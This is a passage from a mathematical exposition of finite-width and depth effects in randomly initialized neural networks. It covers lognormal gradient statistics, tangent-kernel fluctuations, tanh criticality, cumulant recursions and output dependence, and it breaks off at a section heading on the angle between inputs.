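Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, had already found lognormal derivatives in deep Gaussian processes. They considered one-dimensional layers with covariance $\sigma^2e^{-(x-x')^2/(2w^2)}$, where $w$ sets the distance over which the function varies. Each layer's slope at any point is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/w^2$. By the chain rule, the slope of a composition of $L$ layers is a product of $L$ independent Gaussians, so the logarithm of its absolute value is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

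If $\sigma^2/w^2=\pi/2$, the average absolute slope is 1 at every depth, but each layer adds $-0.41$ to the mean of the logarithm of the absolute slope and $\pi^2/8\approx1.23$ to its variance. (The paper states that the variance grows like $L^2$, but the variance of a sum of independent terms like these grows like $L$.) After ten layers, the median absolute slope is about 0.02, and about 11% of absolute slopes exceed 1. Such a function is almost flat over most of its domain, with a few very steep places. In one ten-layer example that Duvenaud and colleagues plotted, the function stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 as the input went from $-4$ to $4$.

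Flat regions tend to persist as layers are added. According to a later version of the paper, once an intermediate layer maps two inputs to the same value, no later layer can separate them, so the function values cluster around a few levels.

With $D$ outputs per layer, the Jacobian of the composition is a product of independent matrices with independent Gaussian entries. If $\sigma^2/w^2=1/D$, these are the matrices of a linear network of width $D$, and the logarithm of $\|Ju\|^2$ has a variance of about $2L/D$ for large $D$. Duvenaud and colleagues examined the *singular values* of the Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. In five dimensions, the largest singular value dominated after six layers, so the function responded mainly to one direction of change in its input. Above 100 dimensions, the singular values stayed fairly even for hundreds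 of layers, and they concluded that the problem was unlikely to affect shallow, wide networks severely.

*How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues, 2018) proves that these compositions produce nearly constant functions with enough layers, and that wider layers can prevent this. *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems* (2020) tracks a squared distance between outputs from layer to layer. The collapse happens for covariance parameters that make the mean of this distance tend to zero.

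### Gradients with respect to the weights

Training changes the weights, so it uses derivatives with respect to them and not with respect to the input. For a network with a single output $f$, the derivative with respect to the weight from unit $j$ of layer $\ell-1$ to unit $i$ of layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W^{(\ell)}_{ij}} = a^{(\ell-1)}_j\,\delta^{(\ell)}_i, \qquad \delta^{(\ell)}_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z^{(\ell)}_i}.$$

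Summing the squared derivatives over all the weights of layer $\ell$ gives $\|a^{(\ell-1)}\|^2\,\|\delta^{(\ell)}\|^2$. The first squared norm contains the factors from the $\ell-1$ hidden layers below. The second is computed backwards from the output through the remaining $L-\ell+1$ hidden layers, each of which contributes a factor with the same distribution as in the forward direction. Every layer's squared gradient norm therefore contains $L$ factors.

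Hu and Huang turned this into an exact result. They write each weight as a constant times a standard Gaussian parameter. Let $K_\ell$ be the sum of the squared derivatives with respect to these parameters in layer $\ell$. They prove (Theorem 3) that $K_\ell$ has the same distribution as a constant times $\|a^{(L)}\|^2$, with the same constant for every layer. In the joint limit, $K_\ell$ is therefore lognormal with $\beta=5L/n$. The corresponding sum for the biases of layer $\ell$ contains only the backward factors, so its log-variance is about $5(L-\ell+1)/n$.

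They tested this on networks with 1, 4 and 14 hidden layers, choosing the widths so that $\beta$ was about 1 (roughly 5, 20 and 70 units per layer). With 1,000 samples of the first layer's contribution, a standard test against the lognormal gave $p$-values of $3.5\times10^{-9}$, 0.014 and 0.12. The contribution clearly isn't lognormal in the shallowest network. For the deepest, the result only shows that any remaining gap between the distribution functions is below roughly 0.04, too small to detect reliably with that sample.

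Under He initialization, $K_\ell$ has the same distribution in every layer, so early layers don't have systematically smaller gradients than late ones, but the layers of a particular network still differ. The contributions of two layers differ only in the factors from the layers between them, which are forward factors for one contribution and backward factors for the other. Each factor has variance $5/n$, and the two in the same layer have covariance $1/n$ because they share its on-off pattern. When $L$ is small compared with $n$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two contributions has a variance of about $8/n$ per layer of separation. In a network of width 1,000, the contributions of two layers 100 apart differ by more than a factor of 2.4 in about a third of random draws.

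### A random tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* adds up products of parameter derivatives at two inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_p}(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_p}(x'),$$

where $\theta_p$ runs over all weights and biases. It determines how training on one input affects the output at another. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces) on a single example $x'$, a small gradient step with learning rate $\lambda$ changes $f(x)$ by about $-\lambda K(x,x')\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial f(x')$.

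Jacot and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit with the usual scaling, $K$ is the same for every draw of the weights and stays constant during training. Training a very wide network of fixed depth then amounts to fitting the data with a kernel chosen in advance.

Depth makes the kernel random. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved for ReLU networks that

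$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{(\mathbb E[K(x,x)])^2}\;\asymp\; e^{5L/n},$$

where $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that don't depend on $L$ or $n$. These constants aren't explicit, so the theorem gives the exponential growth but not the variance at a particular ratio $L/n$.

Hu and Huang bounded every moment from above. The diagonal kernel $K(x,x)$ is the sum of the contributions of all layers, so $K(x,x)$ divided by its mean is a weighted average of variables with mean 1, each with a log-variance of at most about $\beta$. By Jensen's inequality, the $r$th moment of an average is at most the average of the $r$th moments, which gives

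$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^r]}{(\mathbb E[K(x,x)])^r}\le e^{r(r-1)\beta/2}$$

up to an error of order $\sum_i1/n_i^2$. With 50 hidden layers, the standard deviation of $K(x,x)$ is at most about 3.3 times its mean at width 100, and at most 0.23 times its mean at width 5,000. The bound doesn't make the whole kernel lognormal. Its terms are dependent, and a sum of dependent lognormals has no simple distribution in general.

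For ReLU, the weights' contribution to the mean of $K(x,x)$ is the same at every width, unlike the variance. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, likewise found no finite-width corrections on the kernel's diagonal for ReLU, which can only refer to the mean. There are corrections for pairs of different inputs, and the paper's first-order formulas for these followed the statistics of sampled networks from a width of about 20 upwards.

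The kernel also moves during training. For the squared error on one example, Hanin and Nica showed that the average change in $K(x,x)$ at the first step, divided by $\lambda$ and by the mean kernel, is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}.$$

Because $K$ grows in proportion to $L$, a stable step needs $\lambda$ of order $1/L$, and the relative change in $K$ is then of order $\frac{L}{n\,n_0}e^{5L/n}$. For a fixed number of inputs $n_0$, this vanishes in the infinite-width limit but not in the joint limit. The kernel can adapt to the data only if it changes during training. But a large $L/n$ makes training unstable, so Hanin and Nica conjectured that there is a useful range where $L/n$ is small but not zero.

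### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times a derivative. If some derivatives are enormous and others are almost zero, no single learning rate suits the whole network. This is the *exploding and vanishing gradient problem*. If all the derivatives were too small by the same factor, a larger learning rate would fix it, so the serious form of the problem is wide variation in the sizes of the derivatives within one network.

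Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, drew this distinction using the terms *annealed*, for variation across random draws, and *quenched*, for variation within one draw. The paper studies $Z_{pq}$, the derivative of output $q$ with respect to input $p$, in ReLU networks. Its mean square is $1/n_0$ at every depth. The fourth moment lies between two exponentials in

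$$\sum_{i=1}^L\frac1{n_i},$$

and so does the average, over draws of the weights, of the variance of $Z_{pq}^2$ within one network. By these measures, a family of ever deeper networks avoids both forms of the problem exactly when the sum stays bounded. For a given depth and total number of units, equal widths make the sum smallest.

However, this quenched measure doesn't fully isolate the spread within a network. With one output and Gaussian weights, the derivatives with respect to the inputs are close to a Gaussian sample with a common random scale, however deep the network is. Their average variance grows with depth mainly because a few networks have a very large common scale. Differences between layers show the spread within a network better, since the activations and the weight gradients both drift apart across its layers. The sum $\sum_i1/n_i$ also controls the size of that drift.

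In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) measured the variance of the mean squared activation across the layers of a single network. For ReLU networks with He initialization, they proved that the expected value of this variance grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocal layer widths.

They then tested whether the sum predicts how quickly training starts. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The five designs were:

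| Hidden layers | Average width | Average of $1/n_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating widths 30 and 10 | 20 | 1/15 |
| First half 30, second half 10 | 20 | 1/15 |
| First half 10, second half 30 | 20 | 1/15 |
| All of width 15 | 15 | 1/15 |
| All of width 20 | 20 | 1/20 |

At each depth, the first four designs started training at about the same speed, and the last started faster. The results for all five followed nearly the same curve when plotted against $\sum_i1/n_i$. Each point was an average over 100 random initializations.

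The number of hidden units alone does not explain how fast the networks started. The networks with mixed widths had as many hidden units as those of width 20 but started more slowly, at the same speed as the smaller networks of width 15. The order of the layers made little difference, as the theory predicts.

In another experiment, Hanin and Rolnick set the width equal to the depth, which keeps the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths near 1. With suitable initialization, a network of depth 100 then started training faster than one of depth 10. So depth alone doesn't delay the start of training.

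These experiments used small networks, a single dataset and a fixed learning rate, and measured only the beginning of training. They don't establish why a large sum slows training. Hanin and Rolnick suggested that some activations might exceed the computer's numerical precision. They also conjectured that the random sizes of the updates might outweigh the information in the training loss. Very small updates would leave weights at their random starting values, while very large ones would effectively randomize them again.

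The dependence on depth and width extends beyond ReLU. Hanin later proved that, for a wide class of activation functions, a simplified version of the problem occurs if and only if $L/n$ is large.

### Gradients measured during training

In *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*, Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) measured derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs of intermediate layers. They used four image classifiers and the language model BERT, which they trained on two text datasets. For each layer, they compared the absolute values of the nonzero derivatives with several standard distributions. Averaged over layers and training time, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions was 0.02 to 0.07 for the lognormal and 0.22 to 0.46 for the normal. A log-Laplace distribution, whose logarithm has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, fitted almost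 as well, with gaps of 0.05 to 0.09.

Chmiel and colleagues used the better-fitting lognormal to decide how a low-precision number format should divide its bits between range and precision. With gradients stored in six bits, the image classifier ResNet18 reached 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.4% at full precision. The format that would be best for normally distributed gradients gave 67.1%.

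Hu and Huang cite these measurements as agreeing with their theorem, but the theorem describes how one layer's total squared gradient varies over random initializations, while Chmiel and colleagues measured how individual entries vary within a layer during training. In a random ReLU network with Gaussian weights and one input, the nonzero entries of $\delta^{(\ell)}$ are close to a Gaussian sample multiplied by a common length. The absolute values of Gaussian draws differ by about 0.10 from a lognormal with the same log-mean and log-variance, which is more than any of the gaps Chmiel and colleagues found. The product of layer factors therefore doesn't explain the measured shape by itself. Differences between training examples, positions in an image and trained weights could all contribute.

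### Derivative bounds for tanh networks

For sufficiently wide networks, derivatives can be bounded over a whole region of inputs at once. Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, studied networks with the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between $-1$ and $1$ whose slope never exceeds 1. The hidden weights are Gaussian with variance $1/n$, and the biases can have any fixed values. Their theorem requires a width of at least

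$$n\ge C\Big(L^3n_0^2(1+\log n_0)+L^2\big(1+\log\tfrac L\eta\big)\Big)$$

for an unspecified constant $C$. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every first derivative is below a bound that doesn't depend on the depth, for all inputs with entries between 0 and 1. Mixed derivatives with respect to $k$ different inputs grow at most like $L^{k-1}$. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each weight matrix would give a bound that generally grows exponentially with depth. The improvement comes from following the directions that the derivatives actually take through the network, since each new weight matrix is independent of them and typically stretches them by much less.

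For 50 hidden layers and 10 inputs, the width condition requires about $C$ times 40 million units per layer. It also forces $L/n$ towards zero as the depth grows, so the theorem doesn't cover the joint limit. The theorem gives only upper bounds, so it rules out exploding derivatives but not vanishing ones.

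## Smooth and bounded activation functions

The product identity for ReLU networks depends on $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for $c\ge0$, which means that a layer scales weak and strong signals in the same way. Tanh doesn't have this property. It is close to the identity near zero and levels off at $\pm1$, so it passes weak signals almost unchanged and compresses strong ones. With weights of variance $1/n$ and zero biases, a wide tanh layer multiplies a pre-activation variance of 0.01 by 0.98 but a variance of 1 by only 0.39, so the distribution of layer factors depends on the size of the signal.

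Part of the argument survives, though. With Gaussian weights, the units of a layer are still independent Gaussians given the layer before, with a shared variance $V^{(\ell)}$. For one input this variance obeys

$$V^{(\ell+1)}=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi\big(\sqrt{V^{(\ell)}}\,g_i\big)^2,$$

where the $g_i$ are fresh standard Gaussians and, to keep things simple, $C_b$ is a fixed bias contribution (random biases of variance $C_b$ give exactly this). The distribution of $V^{(\ell+1)}$ depends on the earlier layers only through $V^{(\ell)}$, so the sequence is a *Markov chain*. We can still follow a single random number through the network, but the size of each step now depends on where that number is.

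### Cumulants

The *cumulants* $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ of a random variable $z$ are the coefficients in

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{itz}\big]=\sum_{k\ge1}\kappa_k\frac{(it)^k}{k!}.$$

The second cumulant is the variance. For a variable with mean zero, the fourth is $\mathbb E[z^4]-3(\mathbb E[z^2])^2$. All cumulants from the third on are zero for a Gaussian, so they are a natural measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

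For a network output $z=\sqrt V\,g$, with $g$ a standard Gaussian as before, the odd cumulants vanish by symmetry and the fourth is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$. In these terms, the kurtosis is

$$3(1+\rho),\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{(\mathbb E[V])^2}.$$

For ReLU, $\rho$ is exactly $(1+5/n)^L-1$. For other activation functions, we need a way to calculate it.

### Criticality

First, the variance at infinite width has to behave well. For one input, the covariance formula given earlier reduces to

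$$K^{(\ell+1)}=h\big(K^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad h(K)=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\sqrt K\,g)^2\big].$$

If $K$ grows or shrinks exponentially with depth, there is little point in studying small corrections to it. *Criticality* means choosing $C_W$ and $C_b$ to prevent this. Hanin states it as three conditions on a value $K_*$:

- $h(K_*)=K_*$, so the variance stays put once it reaches $K_*$.
- $\chi_\parallel=h'(K_*)=1$, so a small error in the variance neither grows nor shrinks.
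- $\chi_\perp=C_W\,\mathbb E[\varphi'(\sqrt{K_*}\,g)^2]=1$, so a small difference between two inputs of equal length neither grows nor shrinks.

For ReLU, He initialization satisfies all three conditions at every $K_*$. For tanh, the difference $\chi_\parallel-\chi_\perp=C_W\,\mathbb E[\varphi\varphi'']$ is negative at any positive variance, because tanh and its second derivative have opposite signs. Therefore $\chi_\parallel$ and $\chi_\perp$ can both equal 1 only at $K_*=0$, which requires $C_W=1$ and $C_b=0$.

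At criticality, the variance approaches zero slowly. For small $K$ the recursion is $K^{(\ell+1)}\approx K^{(\ell)}-2(K^{(\ell)})^2$, so $1/K$ rises by about 2 per layer and $K^{(\ell)}\approx1/(2\ell)$, whatever the input's length. Away from criticality, the variance approaches its limit exponentially. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures the speed by a depth scale $-1/\log\chi$. At $C_W=0.9$ with zero biases this is 9.5 layers, so the signal has almost vanished after 100 layers.

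Activation functions with the same behaviour at large depth form a *universality class*. ReLU, leaky ReLU and other functions made of two straight lines that meet at the origin belong to one class. Tanh and many other smooth S-shaped functions belong to another. GELU and swish, which are smooth and resemble ReLU, belong to neither class. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a monograph by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, both functions have a critical variance that attracts nearby values on one side and repels them on the other.

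### The fourth-cumulant recursion

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, expanded the distribution of each layer in powers of $1/n$. The idea is to start from the Gaussian of the infinite-width limit and correct it for the randomness of $V$. For a smooth test function $f$ of one pre-activation,

$$\mathbb E[f(z)]=\mathbb E\big[f(\sqrt\kappa\,g)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}8\,\mathbb E\big[f''''(\sqrt\kappa\,g)\big]+O(n^{-2}),$$

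where $\kappa=\mathbb E[V]$. So at first order the only new number is $\mathrm{Var}(V)$.

How this number changes from layer to layer follows from the law of total variance. Given $V^{(\ell)}$, the next variance has mean $h(V^{(\ell)})$ and a sampling error from averaging over $n$ units. Adding the two contributions gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(V^{(\ell+1)}\big)\approx\frac{C_W^2}{n}\Big(\mathbb E[\varphi^4]-\mathbb E[\varphi^2]^2\Big)+\chi_\parallel^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V^{(\ell)}\big),$$

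with $\varphi$ evaluated at $\sqrt{K^{(\ell)}}\,g$ and $\chi_\parallel=h'(K^{(\ell)})$. The first term is the new error of the layer and the second is the error it inherits. The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so the recursion starts from zero.

For ReLU, each layer adds an error of $5K^2/n$. Since $\chi_\parallel=1$, this error does not shrink in later layers, and $\rho\approx5L/n$ at the output. The coefficient is 2 for a linear network and 4.88 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side. If the biases are also random, $K$ grows in proportion to depth and most of the accumulated error comes from the later layers. In that case $\rho$ still grows linearly in $L/n$, but solving the recursion gives a ReLU coefficient of $5/3$ instead of 5.

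**Tanh at criticality.** When $K$ is small, tanh is almost linear and the new error is about $2K^2/n$, as in a linear network. But now $\chi_\parallel\approx1-4K\approx1-2/\ell$, because the curve compresses a signal that is too large more than one that is too small. Dividing the recursion by the square of $K^{(\ell+1)}\approx(1-1/\ell)K^{(\ell)}$ gives

$$\rho_{\ell+1}\approx\frac2n+\Big(1-\frac2\ell\Big)\rho_\ell .$$

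Trying $\rho_\ell=c\,\ell/n$ gives $c=2-2c$, so $c=2/3$ and $\rho\approx2L/(3n)$ at the output.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* shows that every activation function in the tanh class has this same coefficient. A critical tanh network can therefore be 7.5 times as deep as a ReLU network of the same width before it has the same first-order correction. When the output is scaled to variance 1, the density correction given earlier for ReLU applies with $\rho$ in place of $\beta$. The largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions is again about $0.07\rho$, so the Gaussian is a good approximation for ordinary values up to $L/n\approx0.15$, compared with 0.02 for ReLU.

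Finite width also shifts the mean variance of a tanh network by a relative amount of about $-L/(3n)$. The monograph removes this shift at leading order by raising $C_W$ from 1 to $1+2/(3n)$, an adjustment that ReLU networks don't need.

Away from criticality, the errors may not accumulate at all. The extreme case is the perceptron activation, a step function that outputs 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones. A zero-mean Gaussian is positive half the time whatever its variance, so $\chi_\parallel=0$ and errors from earlier layers do not carry over to later ones. *Wide neural networks with general weights* obtains an error bound of order $1/n$ for one input, with no factor of $L$. For bounded activation functions with a bounded slope, such as tanh, it also gives bounds that vanish whenever $L/n$ tends to 0. These bounds allow non-Gaussian weights but hold only for a suitable range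 of weight and bias variances.

### Why the expansion needs small $L/n$

A correction of order $1/n^2$ sounds negligible at width 100. In a deep network it needn't be, because there are many ways to build it. Each pair of layers can contribute one error of order $1/n$ apiece, and there are about $L^2/2$ pairs. In general, about $L^k/k!$ choices of $k$ layers contribute to the term of order $1/n^k$. The exact ReLU result shows this directly:

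$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L=1+\frac{5L}n+\frac{L(L-1)}2\cdot\frac{25}{n^2}+\cdots$$

At width 100, stopping the expansion early gives these values for the kurtosis:

| | $L=2$ | $L=8$ | $L=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order $1/n$ | 3.30 | 4.20 | 10.5 |
| Up to order $1/n^2$ | 3.31 | 4.41 | 19.7 |
| Exact | 3.31 | 4.43 | 34.4 |

At depth 50 the second-order term is larger than the first-order one, even though the width is the same in every column.

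Yaida tested the first-order density on a single handwritten digit, using networks with two hidden layers of widths $n$ and $2n$ and a million random draws for each setting. The density matched the sampled outputs down to $n\approx10$ for linear networks and $n\approx30$ for ReLU. The accumulated log-variance is nearly the same at these two widths, 0.3 for linear networks and 0.25 for ReLU. Because the networks had only two hidden layers, the experiment doesn't test large depth.

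### Gradients of the first layer

Yaida derived the fourth-cumulant recursion using methods from theoretical physics, and the monograph extended the approach to derivatives and training. Hanin later proved much of the initialization theory, including a theorem about the derivatives of an output with respect to the first-layer weights in critical networks of the tanh class.

Take one network, square all these derivatives, and let $M$ and $S$ be the mean and the variance of the squares across the weights. Then

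$$\frac{\mathbb E[S]}{(\mathbb E[M])^2}=C\Big(1+\frac{8L}{3n}+O(L^{-1})+O(n^{-1})+O_L(n^{-2})\Big),$$

where the averages are over random networks, $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the input and on $\varphi$, and the subscript in $O_L$ means that the size of this error may depend on $L$. This is the basis for Hanin's conclusion, mentioned earlier, that $L/n$ governs exploding and vanishing gradients beyond ReLU too.

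The theorem is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The denominator is the square of the average mean, so a few networks with large gradients everywhere can raise the ratio, and at this order they account for the whole effect. The formula holds for every nonzero input, even though the input changes the fourth powers of the derivatives relative to $M^2$. This is possible only if $\mathbb E[M^2]$ also grows by the factor $1+8L/(3n)$, so dividing $\mathbb E[S]$ by $\mathbb E[M^2]$ removes the growth. The growth with $L/n$ comes from differences between random networks, as it does for the input derivatives of ReLU networks.

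Hanin also finds a coefficient of $8/3$ for the relative variance, per unit of $L/n$, of derivatives with respect to the input. This is four times the coefficient for the output, which is $2/3$. Tanh brings a signal that has grown too large back towards its usual size, but nothing does the same for the derivative.

### What is proved about the joint limit

Hanin's theorems cover cumulants of every order at fixed depth: the $2k$th cumulant of an output is of order $n^{-(k-1)}$. For critical networks in the tanh class, there is a sharper result for the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants. Divide the $2k$th cumulant by $(2k-1)!!$ and by the $k$th power of the infinite-width variance. The leading term is then

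$$C_{2k}\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^{k-1},\qquad k=2,3,4.$$

The remaining error is of order $n^{-k}$, with a constant that may depend on $L$. So these results describe networks that are very wide for their depth and don't cover the limit where $L$ and $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio.

Hanin gives the constants as $C_4=2/3$, $C_6=28/15$ and $C_8=8756/315$. A direct calculation from the Markov chain confirms $C_4$ but gives $C_6=16/15$ and $C_8=96/35$. The discrepancy in $C_6$ comes from one coefficient in the sixth-cumulant recursion, which Hanin prints as $-3/8$ and the calculation gives as $+3/4$. These discrepancies don't affect the powers of $L/n$.

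Hanin conjectures that the pattern continues for every $k$ and that the output of any critical network has a limiting distribution in the joint limit, determined by $L/n$ and the activation function. This is a theorem for ReLU, where the limit is the normal-lognormal mixture. For tanh, the output tends to zero, so one must first divide it by its infinite-width standard deviation. Huang and Deng's review still describes finite-width effects as a key frontier.

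We can work out what the tanh limit should be. At small variance the Markov chain is approximately

$$V^{(\ell+1)}\approx V^{(\ell)}-2\big(V^{(\ell)}\big)^2+\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\;V^{(\ell)}\varepsilon_\ell,$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ has mean 0 and variance 1. After $L$ layers both $V$ and its fluctuations are of order $1/n$, so the chain for $nV$ turns into a continuous random process in the time variable $L/n$. Solving it suggests that, with $\xi=L/n$,

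$$\frac{V}{K}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\xi}{\displaystyle\int_0^{\xi}e^{\,s+\sqrt2\,B_s}\,ds},$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose value at time $s$ is Gaussian with variance $s$. The denominator is an integral of lognormal variables, not a single one, so the limit isn't lognormal. Its relative variance is $2\xi/3$ for small $\xi$, as it should be. At $L/n=0.5$ the kurtosis of the output comes out at about 4.1, while the ReLU limit has 36.5.

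This is a derivation, not a proof. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) proves convergence to an equation of this type for smooth activation functions that approach the identity as the width grows. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary tanh, which starts from a variance far above $1/n$.

### Tanh at fixed width and unlimited depth

Now keep the width fixed and let the depth grow, with zero biases to begin with. When $V$ is small, tanh is nearly linear and a layer multiplies $V$ by $C_W\chi^2(n)/n$. Whether small signals die out depends on the average logarithm of that factor,

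$$\lambda=\log C_W+\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{\chi^2(n)}n\Big]\approx\log C_W-\frac1n .$$

The threshold $\lambda=0$ lies at $C_W\approx1.78$ for width 2, 1.11 for width 10 and 1.01 for width 100. The infinite-width critical value $C_W=1$ is below the threshold at every finite width, and so is the adjusted value $1+2/(3n)$ for wide networks. The results below for the two sides of the threshold are derived from the chain using standard probability theorems.

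**Small signals shrink ($\lambda<0$).** Since $|\tanh t|\le|t|$, the tanh network's variance never exceeds that of a linear network with the same random draws $g_i$. The linear network's variance falls exponentially, by the law of large numbers, so the tanh network's does too. The relative difference between a tanh layer and a linear one is of order $V$. These differences then add up to a finite total however deep the network is, and they don't affect the fluctuations of $\log V$ on the scale $\sqrt L$. The central limit theorem for the linear network therefore carries over:

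$$\frac{\log V^{(L)}-\lambda L}{\sqrt L}\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,s^2),\qquad s^2\approx\frac2n .$$

So the lognormal bulk returns, with the linear network's variance of $2/n$ per layer rather than ReLU's $5/n$. At $C_W=1$, this happens only after about $n$ layers, when the random drift becomes a larger effect than the curvature of tanh. The curvature removes a fraction of about $1/\ell$ of the variance at layer $\ell$, while the drift lowers the logarithm of the variance by $1/n$ per layer.

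The collapse is much faster with smaller weights. *Deep limits and cut-off phenomena for neural networks* (2021) simulated tanh networks with weights drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, an older initialization rule. This corresponds to $C_W=1/3$, so the mean squared signal shrinks by at least a factor of three per layer. The distribution collapsed to zero at the numerical precision used, and it behaved very differently above 10 layers than at about 3.

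**Small signals grow ($\lambda>0$).** Because tanh is bounded, $V$ never exceeds $C_W$. It doesn't converge to zero either, because small values tend to grow. Each layer also spreads $V$ over a range of values, so the effect of its starting value fades. Standard results on Markov chains then imply that the distribution of $V$ converges to a single stationary law.

The stationary law of $V$ has an upper limit, so it isn't lognormal, and the output's tail is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with variance $C_W$. Near zero the law follows a power law, and the probability that $V$ is below a small $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^\kappa$. For wide layers with $C_W$ close to 1, $\kappa\approx n\log C_W-1$. Such small values are extremely rare at realistic widths.

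With $C_W=2$, the infinite-width variance settles at about 0.62, where $\chi_\parallel\approx0.55$. Each layer keeps about 30% of the inherited variance of $V$, and $\rho$ levels off near $1.1/n$. At width 100, the output has a kurtosis of about 3.03, whether the network has 50 layers or 5,000. The Gaussian approximation is therefore safe for a single output of such a network at any depth.

Random biases with variance $C_b>0$ keep $V$ between $C_b$ and $C_b+C_W$, so a stationary law exists for every $C_W$. In a ReLU network with He initialization, the same biases instead produce a power-law tail with infinite variance.

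The derivative can grow with depth even when the activation function is bounded. The chain rule multiplies its squared length by a random factor at every layer, and this factor has mean $\chi_\perp$ for a small change perpendicular to the signal. In the example with $C_W=2$, $\chi_\perp\approx1.11$, so the mean squared derivative grows by a factor of about 150 over 50 wide layers. The logarithm of the squared derivative is a sum of weakly dependent terms, and its variance grows by roughly $4/n$ per layer at width $n$, close to the $5/n$ of ReLU. At width 100 and depth 50, the squared derivative is therefore roughly lognormal with a log-variance of about 2, while the output is almost exactly Gaussian.

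Whether the typical derivative grows or shrinks depends on both the width and the weights. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) computed the top Lyapunov exponent of random tanh layers numerically. The exponent was always negative at width 1, and wider layers with the same weight variance were more likely to have a positive one. Very small or very large weights could make the exponent negative at a fixed width. Small weights shrink the derivative directly, while large weights push the units into the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero.

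## Several inputs at once

According to the Gaussian-process theorem, the outputs of a very wide network at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance matrix that is the same for every draw of the weights. At finite width, half of this remains exactly true. Take inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a network with He initialization and Gaussian weights, and freeze its last hidden layer. The outputs at all $m$ inputs are then jointly Gaussian, with covariances

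$$V_{ab}=\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\varphi\big(z_j^{(L)}(x_a)\big)\,\varphi\big(z_j^{(L)}(x_b)\big).$$

But this matrix is random. Its diagonal entries are the random variances of the single-input theory, and its off-diagonal entries are $V_{ab}=\sqrt{V_{aa}V_{bb}}\,\cos\theta_{ab}$, where $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the activation vectors for inputs $a$ and $b$.

The Gaussian-process approximation replaces the whole matrix with the constant matrix given by the infinite-width covariance formula. This fails when $L/n$ is not small, because both the lengths and the angles vary from network to network, and in a ReLU network the angles also shrink faster than the formula predicts.

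### Uncorrelated but dependent outputs

Start with two outputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, at the same input. Like any two units in one layer, they are uncorrelated but share a random variance $V$, so their squares are correlated. If each output has variance 1, then for a ReLU network

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\mathrm{Var}(V)=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1 .$$

Under the normal-lognormal mixture for width 100 and 50 hidden layers, an output falls beyond four standard deviations in about one draw in 110. When one of the two outputs is that large, the other is too in about 22% of networks, because they share $V$. If the outputs were independent, this would happen in only 0.9% of those networks.

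Nica and Ortmann describe the dependence through the joint density. To first order it is the product of the two separate densities and the factor

$$1+\frac\kappa4(x^2-1)(y^2-1),\qquad \kappa=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1 .$$

At width 64 with four hidden layers, $\kappa$ is 0.35, so two outputs are about 1.8 times as likely to both be near 2 as they would be if they were independent. Hanin finds that in critical networks in the tanh class, too, $L/n$ controls both the dependence between units and the fluctuations of each unit.

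Similarly, with several inputs, the covariance between $z_1(x_a)z_1(x_b)$ and $z_2(x_c)z_2(x_d)$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(V_{ab},V_{cd})$, so all the fourth cumulants come from the covariances between entries of the random matrix $V$. Nica and Ortmann proved that including these cumulants in the density reduces the error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$ for any finite set of inputs and outputs. They measure the error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They also report that Celli independently obtained errors of order $n^{-m}$ for every $m$ by keeping more terms.

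These rates hold at fixed depth and require the infinite-width covariance matrix to be invertible. In a ReLU network, that matrix gets closer to singular with every layer. The expansion also becomes less accurate as depth grows, as it does for one input. At width 64 and depth 32, the first-order recursion gives $\kappa=2.5$, while the exact value is 10.1.

### How the angle between two inputs shrinks

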